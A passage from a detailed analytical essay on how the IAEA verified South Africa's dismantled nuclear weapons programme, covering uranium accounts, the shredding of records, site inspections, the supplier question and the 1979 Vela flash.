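The AEC's claim that the missing U-235 was in the tails later gained some indirect support. South Africa's second, larger enrichment plant, the Z Plant, made only LEU and also had an unexplained discrepancy. When inspectors modelled its operation day by day, they found a period in which the operators had logged far more U-235 going into the tails store than the accountants had. Samples of the stored tails showed that the operators were right. The accountants had been using inaccurate nominal values, and Baeckmann and colleagues report that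 correcting them removed most of the discrepancy. This shows that errors in the AEC's books could make uranium appear to be missing when nobody had hidden it, though it does not prove that the same thing happened at the Y Plant.

Work on the HEU inventory also continued after the IAEA reached its conclusion. Thousands of waste drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, and some held small quantities of HEU. The AEC and the IAEA spent years measuring the drums. Their measurements increased the declared stock, though Albright thinks only by a relatively small amount.

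### North Korea's dates did not match

In 1992 the IAEA also found a different kind of problem while checking North Korea's initial report. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. The declared amount was about one percent of the significant quantity for plutonium, the 8 kg that the IAEA associates with a bomb.

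Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Operators extract it by dissolving the used fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. This leaves liquid waste, and traces of plutonium settle on equipment. Inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories abroad.

The laboratories could date the separation because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then, to a close approximation:

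years since separation = ln(1 + R) / 0.048

A ratio of 0.05 means that separation took place about one year ago, and a ratio of 0.16 means about three years ago. Traces from a single campaign should all give roughly the same date. The North Korean samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The mixture of isotopes in North Korea's plutonium product also did not match the mixture in the waste. This mixture depends on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor and under what conditions. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not separate its isotopes from one another, so the product and the traces of plutonium in the waste should have the same mixture if they came from the same fuel. The IAEA concluded that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, though it could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

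South Africa's discrepancy was far larger by weight, but it was in a total, where poor measurement could easily explain it, and it shrank as the AEC provided more information. North Korea had made a specific claim about one campaign in one year, and careless record-keeping could not have changed the age of the plutonium on the equipment.

To estimate how much plutonium was missing, the inspectors wanted to examine two sites they believed held reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, saying that these were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which would allow it to go beyond the usual places and information. Kelley counts only two cases in about fifty years in which the IAEA has invoked this right, this one and Romania in 1992, and considers both minor. On 12 March, twelve days before de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's bombs, North Korea announced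 that it would leave the NPT.

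## Deciding which records to keep and which to destroy

On 17 March 1993, five days after North Korea announced it would leave the NPT, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the documents of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. They finished on 23 March, according to the IAEA's chronology, and he told parliament about the bombs the next day. Two IAEA inspectors were at the AEC when he spoke, following up on the uranium inventory, so showing the agency the papers before destroying them would not have taken long.

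The order completed a plan almost three years old. The dismantling procedures de Klerk approved in July 1990 already provided for destroying design information, and ISIS reports that work on the drawings, photographs and components began in 1992. Part of the delay was practical, since getting all the technical drawings back had taken much longer than taking the bombs apart, according to PPNN's summary of the Zimbabwe workshop.

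De Klerk told parliament that all the hardware and design information was gone, which was not quite true. Some drawings, photographs and partly destroyed components still existed when inspectors visited in April, and the destruction of lesser components continued into 1994. Barletta and Ellington, citing the arms control scholar Mitchell Reiss, date the destruction of the last policy papers to 24 March, the day of the speech.

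It is unclear how many documents officials destroyed. *The dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons* (South African History Online, 2011) gives the usual figure, 12,000, as an estimate with no source. It also places the destruction alongside the dismantling of 1990 and 1991, which does not fit the IAEA's dates. The IAEA gave no number. The 12,000 figure may be right, but it is safer to treat it as a guess.

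### What the surviving records could prove

| Record | What it could help to show | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating logs of the Y Plant | How much HEU the plant could have made | Survived |
| HEU transfers between the AEC and Armscor | Whether all the HEU came back from the bomb-makers | Survived |
| "Build-history" log books | Which parts went into each device | Survived until at least April 1993 |
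| Handwritten dismantling lists | Which parts workers removed from the deliverable bombs | Survived until at least April 1993 |
| Natural and depleted uranium in experimental devices | How much experimental work took place | Nobody kept any |
| Dismantling of the demonstration device | What happened to its non-nuclear parts | Nobody kept any |
| Design drawings and photographs | How much HEU each bomb needed | Mostly destroyed by 23 March 1993 |
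| Policy papers | When and why the government made its decisions | Many destroyed, some survived |

The plant logs went back to the mid-1970s, and South Africa had no duty to keep them that long. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state to keep its records for at least five years, and South Africa signed its agreement only in 1991, after the plant had closed. Without the logs, inspectors would have had little evidence except the badly measured tails.

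The HEU transfer records were useful because two organisations had kept them. The AEC recorded what it sent to Armscor and what it got back, and Armscor separately recorded the HEU parts it removed from the bombs. The IAEA team could compare the two sets of records, and it concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU it received. An official who wanted to hide a bomb core would have had to falsify both sets, which is harder than falsifying one, though both organisations belonged to the same government.

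The log books and dismantling lists were weaker evidence that nothing was hidden. Inspectors compared the weapons' build history with the lists workers wrote while dismantling them, then checked the identification numbers on the remaining components. Everything agreed, so it was hard to doubt that Armscor had built and dismantled these weapons. But if Armscor had wanted to hide another bomb, it would have left that bomb out of both sets of records.

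No dismantling list covered the demonstration device, which the AEC built in 1979 for an underground test, or the experimental devices that preceded the production models. Inspectors had to rely largely on South Africa's account of what had happened to the non-nuclear parts of these devices. The demonstration device's uranium core was less of a worry, because the audit of HEU transfers covered it.

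The AEC and Armscor also kept no record of how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices. They told the inspectors that they had regarded it as ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value, much as the plant's managers had viewed the tails. The IAEA checked the metal that Armscor had returned and saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing. Neither material can serve as the core of a gun-type bomb, so the lack of records mainly leaves doubt about how many experiments took place.

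The loss of policy papers has had a more lasting effect on the history. South African officials disagree even about when the project became a weapons programme. Barletta and Ellington record that de Klerk dated the change to 1974, Stumpf to 1977 and Armscor to October 1978. A full set of minutes would probably settle the date.

### Bomb designs as evidence

A drawing of a bomb core could save another country or a terrorist group a great deal of work. It also shows how much HEU each bomb needed, which inspectors can use to test a state's account of how many it built. Suppose M is the HEU that went to the bomb-makers, S is what they lost or returned as scrap, and m is the amount in each core. The number of cores they could have made at one time is:

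n = (M − S) / m

By Albright's figures, M − S is about 385 kg. That is enough for seven cores at 55 kg each, or fifteen at the 25 kg Milhollin assumed. Inspectors could also have found m by weighing intact cores, but none were left.

In this case an inspector needs one number and a reason to trust it, and does not have to publish the drawing. But somebody still has to see the drawing, and most IAEA inspectors are not allowed to, because they come from more than a hundred countries without nuclear weapons and the agency is not supposed to spread knowledge of how to make them. In 1993 Kelley, an American, was the only IAEA employee with the right clearance from a nuclear-weapon state. He conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details, with help from a cleared Russian contractor on the June visit. He could not share those details with the IAEA, so he left them out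 of the statement of findings he gave Blix. He recalls that some people from states without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get design information.

The arrangement worked, but it meant that the IAEA and its member states had to trust one man's reading of the designs. Having a Russian there helped, since Russia would have had little reason to go along with an American cover-up. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA explored a technical solution through the Trilateral Initiative. They tested "information barriers", which show inspectors whether an item passes an automated check without revealing any secret measurements. They never put the system into use, and Kelley writes that the risk of leaks to inspectors from other countries seemed too great. It could have done little for South Africa anyway, because the bombs no longer existed.

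After the shredding, the IAEA team advised South Africa to destroy any remaining drawings, photographs and components that could reveal the design of the core or the dimensions of other sensitive parts. Components should be destroyed so thoroughly that nobody could measure or reproduce their critical dimensions or recognise what they were for, and rebuilding them would be no quicker or cheaper than designing them again. South Africa was also told to keep the archive records for three months, in case the team needed further clarification, and then to destroy those too.

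The advice about drawings was reasonable once a cleared inspector had studied them. Three months was much too short for the rest. If the archive records included the log books and dismantling lists, the team was recommending the destruction of the best evidence that Armscor had taken the weapons apart. Nobody outside the IAEA could then have checked the agency's work.

### Why the government destroyed the papers

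The most defensible reason for shredding the papers is that they could have helped someone else build a bomb. This reason has some support from the IAEA, whose inspectors had no stake in protecting de Klerk and advised destroying the remaining designs too. But it does not explain why officials also destroyed policy papers, which would have been of little use to a bomb designer.

Some officials had hoped to keep the whole programme deniable. That could explain why the destruction began in 1992, but it doesn't explain well why it continued in the final week, when the president was about to reveal everything.

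Alternatively, the government may have wanted to deny the ANC the designs as well as the bombs. Babbage argues in *White Elephants* that it disarmed to "tie the hands" of its successor. If so, it is unlikely to have left the drawings behind. South African History Online notes that most of those involved in the decision to disarm later denied this motive, and that the surviving records do not settle the question.

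Verne Harris, a South African archivist, has no doubt that the nuclear papers were part of the mass destruction of sensitive state records between 1990 and 1994. He wrote this in a ZNetwork article when commentators were holding up South Africa as an example for Iraq. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Volume ONE Chapter EIGHT*, from the official inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, describes a coordinated effort, approved by the Cabinet, to keep the old government's secrets from the next one. The intelligence service began destroying its records systematically in 1991, the police Security Branch in 1992 and the defence force in 1993.

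Harris shows that the nuclear shredding fits a pattern, though he cites no order connecting it to the rest of that pattern. The choice of which records to keep is perhaps better evidence of motive. South Africa kept the uranium accounts, which it needed for the IAEA, and destroyed both the drawings and the policy papers. A government worried only about proliferation would have destroyed the drawings but kept the policy papers. South Africa's government was probably worried about proliferation, but it probably also wanted to hide its own past.

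De Klerk appointed an independent auditor, Wynand Mouton, a retired nuclear physicist and university professor who reported directly to him. Mouton's job was to oversee the dismantling and make sure that the uranium went back to the AEC and that all the hardware was recovered and destroyed. He favoured taking the bombs apart one at a time. Destroying half of every bomb first would have been faster, but he thought the slower method would help the team get used to the decision.

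Mouton was independent of Armscor and the AEC, so he could help assure de Klerk that neither had kept anything back. He could do much less to reassure people who distrusted de Klerk. A foreign witness would have carried more weight with them, and de Klerk later spoke as though there had been one. *SA nuclear technology was destroyed, says De Klerk* (Mail & Guardian, 2004) reports him as saying that South Africa's nuclear technology was destroyed under IAEA supervision. The IAEA did watch workers fill in the test shafts in July 1993, but South Africa had destroyed the bombs and most of the papers before it told the agency about the programme.

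Some records survived the shredding, including De Klerk's signed order to dismantle the bombs. The South African History Archive (SAHA, 2010) obtained the release of a top-secret 1975 military agreement with Israel, which included a clause keeping the agreement's existence secret. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that some operatives had taken files as "insurance policies". In 1997 the new intelligence agency came across trunks of classified papers on the country's chemical and biological weapons programme.

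A state that says it has destroyed every copy of a bomb design is making another claim about completeness, which is even harder to check than a claim about uranium. Inspectors can compare the amounts of uranium produced, used and remaining, but they can't do the same for drawings, which anyone with a photocopier can duplicate. Destroying the official set makes a leak less likely by an unknown amount, but it certainly prevents inspectors from examining that set.

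### How the IAEA lost its own files

The IAEA then lost much of its own evidence about South Africa. Outsiders, mainly the UN and the United States, had directed much of the inspection work in Iraq, and the agency was determined to control the South African visits itself. Kelley recalls that Blix told team members to hand in all their records and tell member states nothing. Several governments' delegations in Vienna tried to learn more. The team leader kept the photographs, daily reports and supporting documents locked away.

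After offices moved and people retired, staff looking for the IAEA's files in 2004 found almost none. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year. The published summaries give the IAEA's conclusions but not the detailed observations behind them. No government had a copy because the IAEA had not shared the files.

Kelley has reconstructed much of the technical history from memory. His account is valuable, but he wrote it 27 years later, and on many points he is the only person who examined the evidence. Anyone who doubts the IAEA's verdict on the weapons programme can no longer go through the inspectors' notes.

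### What to seal, copy and destroy

The first of Kelley's six lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is not to destroy evidence before somebody has analysed it thoroughly. Both governments and inspectors have made this mistake. Iraq's government destroyed weapons without recording it, which caused years of trouble. Inspectors in Iraq once asked about a building that they themselves had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up.

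French specialists used a better method in Baghdad in early 2003, when inspectors searched the computers of trading companies. They made two exact copies of each hard drive, took one away to study and left the other with the Iraqi authorities under an IAEA seal. They also calculated a digital fingerprint of the data, a code that changes if anyone alters a single bit, so that either side could later prove that the other had tampered with its copy. After the invasion the FBI found some of the sealed drives, but the IAEA never got them back, which is a good reason not to rely on one copy.

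A state preparing to reveal a weapons programme should stop all shredding before the announcement and list every document it has. In the first days afterwards, it should copy and fingerprint the production logs, material accounts, transfer records, build histories and dismantling lists. It should keep the originals under joint seal and give the inspectors a set with any design details blacked out. After what happened in Vienna, a third set should go to another institution. Nobody should destroy these records while the state still has the material they describe. In South Africa, work to measure the HEU in some of the waste went on until 2012.

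Policy papers should go into a closed national archive. As Harris accepts, the state may have good reason to withhold the names of suppliers and weapons scientists, but it can do that without destroying the papers.

Bomb drawings are the only records the state should plan to destroy, and it should destroy them last. Until then they should stay under joint seal. Cleared inspectors from at least two nuclear-weapon states should read them and sign a statement of the amount of HEU per device, the part numbers and the dates. Once the inspectors have settled how many devices the state built and no longer need the drawings, they should watch the state destroy them and keep a list of what it destroyed. In South Africa that point would have come around September 1993, six months after the shredding.

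A government that fears theft, or its own successors, may be unwilling to wait that long. It can instead hand the drawings to a nuclear-weapon state, as happened with the bomb designs found in Libya. The IAEA first wanted to destroy the designs on the spot, but its director general realised they were important legal evidence.

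## Inspecting South Africa's weapon sites and reaching a verdict

The IAEA had no legal right to investigate South Africa's bomb programme, which had ended before the country joined the NPT. Its inspectors went because de Klerk invited them. Kelley calls the trips "transparency visits", because the inspectors could observe and report but could not make South Africa correct anything. The CIA noted at the time that the job was new for the IAEA.

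Two inspectors who were already at Pelindaba toured some of the main weapon sites the day after the speech. A full team then visited from 22 April to 4 May, from 3 to 11 June and from 9 to 13 August, according to the IAEA (Kelley's dates differ by a few days). About a dozen people made each visit, and most worked on the uranium accounts. The rest had to establish what the programme had consisted of, visit every place it had used and check that nothing usable was left.

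Kelley examined the bomb designs because he was the only IAEA employee with weapons clearance. This took about 30 person-days in the field, while his colleagues spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium. That division of effort was sensible because only the uranium accounts could show how much HEU there had been.

### Matching numbered parts to the log books

Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in the PNNL conversations that the inspectors began by asking which pieces had gone into each bomb. For each one, Armscor had kept a box of papers and some important parts, including electronics. The team used the part numbers to inventory the surviving pieces of each bomb.

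The papers were in Afrikaans, so Perricos took along a Norwegian colleague who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The two spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers. This seems to conflict with Kelley's account, in which he alone examined the designs. Perhaps Perricos and his colleague followed the part numbers while Kelley studied the physics. But Perricos says Blix gave him special permission to see the information, so the two tasks were probably less strictly separated than Kelley suggests.

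The boxes also held a lot of routine factory paperwork, including many certificates approving parts that did not meet a specification. A forger could have invented these certificates, but would have had little reason to make up so many small failures.

The build records also explained a gap in production. The Y Plant was running reliably by 1982, yet Armscor completed no bombs between the end of that year and the middle of 1988. Without the records, an analyst might have suspected that the HEU was going into undeclared bombs. According to Kelley, a safety fault caused the gap. Engineers had set two sections of the gun barrel out of line so that the uranium projectile could not reach the rest of the core until the last few seconds before detonation. When they dropped a dummy bomb, the projectile got through anyway. In a real bomb this would have caused a nuclear explosion, so Armscor spent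 years redesigning the mechanism while the HEU accumulated in storage.

The IAEA's summary dates the first production bomb to August 1987. According to Kelley's build dates, only the front half of a bomb was finished that month, and the rear half followed in June 1988.

The inspectors also checked South Africa's account by interviewing AEC and Armscor staff. The engineer in charge of assembling the bombs told them that it was important to bring the uranium pieces together slowly to avoid an accident. Kelley says the engineer misunderstood the physics, which fits South Africa's account that Armscor had shut the AEC's physicists out of the work. Interviews could also mislead. One French-speaking inspector nearly accused the guides of lying when they said they took electronics to a certain building for "burn-in", because nobody could safely burn anything there. The guides meant running new electronics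 for about 100 hours to see whether they failed.

### What the site visits turned up

South Africa supplied a provisional list of sites, and the team added others.

| Site | Part in the programme |
|---|---|
| Pelindaba | HEU production, early research and the first device |
| Circle | Manufacture, assembly and storage of the later bombs |
| Advena, near Circle | New laboratories for more advanced designs, nearly complete when the programme ended |
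| Somchem, near Cape Town | Early experiments with the gun mechanism |
| Witbank | Disused coal mine that temporarily held the first device |
| Roedtan | Vault in an ammunition depot, intended for storing bombs |
| Vastrap | Two shafts for underground tests |
| Gouriqua, near Mossel Bay | Site for a reactor that nobody built |
| Potchefstroom | Explosives tests |

Kelley describes the Potchefstroom site, a small bunker on an artillery range, as one of the few unknown facilities the IAEA discovered during the visits. Engineers from Circle had used it for research on implosion bombs, which squeeze the nuclear material with explosives and need less of it than a gun-type bomb. In 1990 they surrounded an aluminium ball with explosive and tried to crush it evenly. The blast started a brush fire, and they never found the ball.

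The inspectors took away a piece of shrapnel and had a laboratory test it for radioactivity. They did not expect to find HEU, because South Africa had said the test explosion involved no nuclear material, but the metal carried a slight trace of it. This could have meant that South Africa had exploded a device containing HEU and not declared it. The inspectors asked about the explosion without revealing the laboratory's result. The South Africans said that workers had machined the metal parts on the same lathes at Circle that they used for HEU, and the IAEA accepted this explanation.

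The explanation is quite convincing because the South Africans gave it without knowing what they had to explain. The inspectors tried not to ask leading questions, though Kelley says only that he hopes they succeeded. He does not mention any test of the lathes, which Armscor had decontaminated by then.

At Somchem the inspectors learned that staff had been studying depleted uranium for armour-piercing munitions. The AEC had been casting and machining the metal for them. This surprised and greatly embarrassed the foreign ministry and an Armscor guide. The IAEA found no connection with the bombs, but the episode shows that even an honest government can leave something out of a declaration because its officials do not know about it.

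### What counted as destroyed

Armscor's workers cut up and melted sensitive metal parts and detonated the explosive ones. The IAEA and South Africa agreed that the Vastrap shafts would be "rendered useless" once restoring them was harder or more expensive than building new ones. This rule was much like the IAEA's test for "destroyed" components.

One shaft was 391 metres deep and the other 215, and both were less than a metre wide. In the last week of July 1993, with inspectors watching, workers filled them with sand, scrap iron and drums of cement, and cast plugs of reinforced concrete at several depths. Members of the team returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless.

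Earlier, South Africa had capped the deeper shaft with concrete, and birds and rodents had left tracks in it while it was wet. The inspectors had a photograph of the tracks, so they would have noticed a replacement cap. Kelley also recalls that somebody had put a stand for draining engine oil over the shaft, to support a story that the shed above it was a garage. He dates this to the first visit of 1993, but it makes more sense in 1992, when South Africa was still hiding the programme. If so, the deception that year included a staged object as well as an evasive answer.

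Filling the test shafts did little to reduce South Africa's ability to make bombs. The country could have drilled new shafts at similar cost, and a gun-type bomb is simple enough that a state can rely on it without a test. But filling the shafts, which was done in front of witnesses, did remove a quick way to stage a test.

The rest of the destruction was less thorough. Armscor kept its machine tools for commercial work. Kelley writes that workers cut up the gun barrels but stored some parts, including the tampers, the heavy metal jackets that hold a core together for an instant as it explodes. He also says South Africa kept the bombs intact at Circle, without their uranium, until 1993 in case it changed its mind. This fits the IAEA's chronology and suggests that the government's commitment to disarm was less final in 1991 than it later appeared. However, none of these parts could have made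 a bomb without HEU.

### What the inspectors agreed not to ask

Before the visits, the IAEA agreed not to investigate the foreign sources of equipment, materials, software or expertise, or ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. South Africa wanted to protect suppliers because the trade had taken place under international sanctions, and people and companies still in the country could have faced prosecution. It was also wary of exposing its conventional forces so soon after the war in Angola.

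The ban on questions about delivery probably did little harm. American specialists inspected South Africa's missile programme under a separate arrangement and destroyed much of its capability. The South Africans also did not always enforce the ban. When somebody asked the range of a missile, the lead host asked a colleague how far it was to Luanda, the Angolan capital, and gave that distance, 2,200 km, as the answer.

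The limit on supplier questions had more serious consequences. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from the Netherlands for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He built a network of suppliers for Pakistan and later used it to sell equipment to other countries, including Libya. In 2004 South African police raided an engineering works in Vanderbijlpark and found most of an enrichment plant that Libya had ordered. The Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006) reports that it included the equipment to serve 5,832 centrifuges.

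Gerhard Wisser, managing director of Krisch Engineering, pleaded guilty on 4 September 2007. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007) lists seven counts. He admitted making systems for the Libyan plant between 1999 and 2003 and trying to export them. He also admitted making three autoclaves, heated pressure vessels used in enrichment plants, for Pakistan's weapons programme in 1994 and 1995. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, names South Africa among thirteen countries where companies or other entities had supplied the network's Libyan order.

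The link with the apartheid bomb programme is less certain. Johan Meyer, a co-owner of the raided works who became a state witness, had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Prosecutors alleged that Krisch had also worked on the nuclear programme, and that the German company Leybold Heraeus had supplied the programme with a valve that was then smuggled into South Africa. An American embassy cable, published as Scoop's *AQ Khan Trial*, records that Wisser admitted working with Khan and with Gotthard Lerch, a former head of Leybold's vacuum division. But the offences he admitted began in 1994, so his plea does not confirm the prosecutors' allegations about earlier years.

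If those allegations are true, a list of suppliers in 1993 could have drawn attention to Krisch and Leybold a year before the earliest offence that Wisser admitted. The IAEA might not have acted on the list, since it had little experience of tracing illegal trade. South Africa might also have refused the visits if they had put its suppliers at risk. But the IAEA could have asked for the names in confidence and promised not to use them in prosecutions over the old programme.

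At Somchem, the inspectors found another lead but could not pursue it. While they waited in a conference room, their hosts showed them a publicity film about the plant. In it, fibre was wound into tubes for missile bodies, a technique that can also make rotors for gas centrifuges. The team asked to see the winding shop. The managers left and came back with a foreign ministry official, and South Africa refused the request because centrifuges were outside the agreed scope.

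Kelley later learned that South Africa had a promising centrifuge programme using rotors from Somchem. He thinks a more assertive IAEA might have examined it and prevented some of the later proliferation. He also suggests that magnets made at Circle may have helped Khan's network, but this is an inference. In his later paper, however, Kelley writes that South Africa granted every request for a visit and that the agreed limits did not stop the inspectors from resolving the case.

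The refusal at Somchem matters for completeness as well as for smuggling, because a second method of enrichment could have produced HEU that never appeared in the Y Plant's records. Kelley says only that the AEC was testing centrifuges, and nothing suggests that the centrifuges made any HEU. But the IAEA's 1993 report does not mention them, so it gives no reason for ruling them out as a source of undeclared HEU.

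### The verdict and seventeen more years

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme", but it did not say that South Africa had no hidden bomb. Its team had found "no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" that South Africa had not made useless or converted to peaceful or commercial use.

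The 2008 report on Libya defines this kind of language. "Consistent" means that a state's account has no internal contradictions and matches everything the IAEA knows. "Not inconsistent" means that the IAEA has found nothing credible against the account but has too little information to confirm it. The IAEA gave Libya's overall account the weaker description, partly because Libya had few documents, even though it had given inspectors more access than its agreements required. The IAEA may not have used these exact definitions in 1993, but the comparison suggests that South Africa gained a lot by keeping its plant logs and log books.

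The IAEA also planned to keep using South Africa's standing invitation, which gave inspectors full access to any site connected with the old programme. They had to request access to other places case by case. Perricos remembers a broader promise, a letter offering access "anytime, anyplace to anyone". The invitation was useful because ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, and many of the old workshops no longer had any. For years inspectors followed machine tools and presses from Circle to their new owners and checked that the equipment was being used for peaceful work.

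The IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, according to South African History Online. Ten years later a special mission returned to Pelindaba, Circle, Advena, Somchem and other sites, interviewed staff and inspected the equipment again. It found no sign of nuclear work at the sites capable of supporting a new programme, and the special monitoring ended. South Africa had already accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002.

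The IAEA first drew its broader conclusion about South Africa for 2010, seventeen years after its verdict on the bombs, while staff were still measuring the HEU in the waste drums. Kelley regards the waste as an accounting problem rather than a sign that the weapons programme might return.

### Why other governments accepted the result

Governments rarely explain why they believe such a finding. In December 1993 the US State Department's intelligence bureau titled a paper "South Africa: Nuclear case closed?", which suggests that Washington considered the matter at least nearly settled. Other governments later trusted South Africa to keep its highly enriched uranium, which is clearer evidence that they believed the finding.

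Access helped South Africa win trust, but it cannot explain that trust on its own, because Libya was also very open after 2003 and was not trusted as much. The programme's small size made the inspectors' work easier. One plant had made all the declared HEU, and only about 150 people could work at Circle at a time. But a small programme is also easier to hide, so its size is weak evidence that South Africa had declared everything. The uranium accounts were much stronger evidence, because they gave outsiders a reason to believe the declaration without relying on de Klerk's word.

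The change of government probably mattered just as much. The ANC, which had suspected de Klerk's government of hiding uranium, won the 1994 election and took control of the AEC and Armscor. It could now question the people who had built the weapons, and it had a strong political reason to expose anything its predecessors had hidden. Nobody has found a hidden bomb since. In 1998 South Africa ratified the treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in 1999 it ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests.

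The ANC's doubts were still reasonable, and it could not settle all of them by taking office. Most of the papers were gone. Perricos recalls that inspectors followed trucks full of the remaining weapon records into the desert and burned the records. The new government could interview the engineers, but it could not repeat the IAEA's comparison of parts and log books.

As late as 2021, the University of the Witwatersrand and the verification research group VERTIC held a workshop on whether the IAEA's work had given "sufficient assurance". VERTIC (2021) describes South Africa as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards. The amount needed for one bomb core is well within the published uncertainty in the estimate of that material, so accepting the verdict also means relying on a judgement that South Africa had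 no reason to keep a core.

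## Explaining an unresolved signal: the 1979 Vela flash

During the 1993 visits, the inspectors asked South African officials several times about a flash of light that an American satellite had recorded in 1979. Many people suspected that it came from a South African bomb. If they were right, the government was lying about its programme, and the logs behind the uranium accounts might be false too. South Africa denied testing a bomb but could not prove that it hadn't, and experts still disagree about what caused the flash.

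### What the satellite recorded

Vela 6911 belonged to a fleet of satellites that the United States had launched to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty banned. At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, it was about 110,000 km above the South Atlantic when two of its light sensors, called bhangmeters, triggered. Bhangmeters use a silicon photodiode to record how the brightness of a flash changes over fractions of a millisecond, but they do not take pictures. A third sensor that might have located the flash did not trigger because the light was too faint, so analysts could place the flash only within an area several thousand kilometres across.

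Both sensors recorded a short peak, a dip after about 5 milliseconds and a much longer peak at about 53 milliseconds. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain why a nuclear explosion in air produces this pattern. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its surface, a shock front of hot, opaque air, cools. As the front cools further, it becomes transparent and light escapes from the even hotter interior, so the brightness rises again. The second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the energy. Larger explosions take longer to reach the dip and the second peak, and the times recorded in 1979 fit a yield of one to two kilotons (equivalent to 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of TNT).

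### Why the Ruina panel doubted a test

American officials at first thought the flash was a nuclear test. In October a panel sponsored by the CIA found the signals consistent with one, and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote that he would bet two to one on a nuclear test, according to *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). Then the White House science adviser appointed eight scientists, including Garwin, to look for a natural cause or a false alarm. Their chairman was Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. One member said the panel had started with odds of four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against.

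The panel doubted that the flash was a nuclear explosion mainly because the satellite's two sensors did not record the second peak as expected. For twelve earlier explosions, the panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's, and the points fell along a narrow line. The first peak of the 1979 flash fitted this pattern, but the second did not. Two sensors about 30 cm apart should record a distant explosion in the same way, but may record a small object close to the satellite differently. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had already recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, known as "zoo" events.

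Wright and De Geer think the satellite distorted its own recording of the flash. Its sensors normally cancelled out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once they triggered. As the satellite rotated, the changing background then distorted the recording. This distortion usually began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off the twelve earlier recordings where it started. But tests after the flash showed that on Vela 6911 it could begin after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after only 2, which was early enough to alter the second peak. A memory fault, which the panel's report did not mention, had also destroyed the second half of the satellite's recordings from July 1972 to March 1978, so analysts had no recent explosion to compare with the flash.

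The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels were next to the sensors, and most debris from a collision would have flown straight out from the panel, out of the sensors' view. None of the "zoo events", the other unexplained light signals recorded by Vela satellites, had a first peak like that of a nuclear explosion.

Wright and De Geer overstate one argument, however. They estimate a probability of 0.017 that a zoo event would be roughly as faint as the 1979 flash and last more than 100 milliseconds. They equate this with one event in 5,000, but it is about one in 59, which would not be surprising in their sample of 83. The flash lasted 380 milliseconds and no zoo event lasted more than about 300, but the shape of the first peak is much better evidence that the flash was not a zoo event. Nobody has published a recording corrected for the background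 light, but abnormal background readings were a known problem with this satellite. By contrast, nobody has shown that a meteoroid could produce both peaks.

Politics may also have affected the inquiry. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash, and confirmation of an Israeli test could have wrecked it. Jack Varona, a senior Defense Intelligence Agency official, called the panel's report a "whitewash". Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 meeting of former officials and scientists, where panel member Richard Muller said it was insulting to suggest that the scientists had given in to pressure. John Despres, formerly of the CIA, thought pressure would have been unnecessary because the intelligence was too weak to justify action. The panel's instructions probably mattered more than any pressure. The panel had to consider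 whether something other than a bomb could explain the flash, and it never calculated how likely its alternative was.

### Underwater sound and radioactive sheep

If the flash was a nuclear explosion near the sea surface, it should also have made a sound. In much of the ocean there is a layer, typically about a kilometre down, where sound travels most slowly. Sound waves bend back towards this layer and can travel thousands of kilometres along it. At 02:43, three American hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, recorded a sharp pulse. The Naval Research Laboratory estimated from the spread of the signal that it had travelled about 10,000 km:

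10,000 km ÷ 1.5 km per second ≈ 111 minutes

That puts the source at 00:52, almost exactly when the satellite recorded the flash. The laboratory placed the source near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory about 2,200 km south-east of Cape Town.

The match is less precise than it looks, because a 10 percent error in the distance would shift the time by 11 minutes. The sound also came from the south-south-west, while the islands lie south-east of Ascension. In a sequel with the same main title, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) suggest that an undersea ridge near Antarctica reflected the sound. That is physically reasonable, since underwater mountains partly block the direct route, but it adds another assumption.

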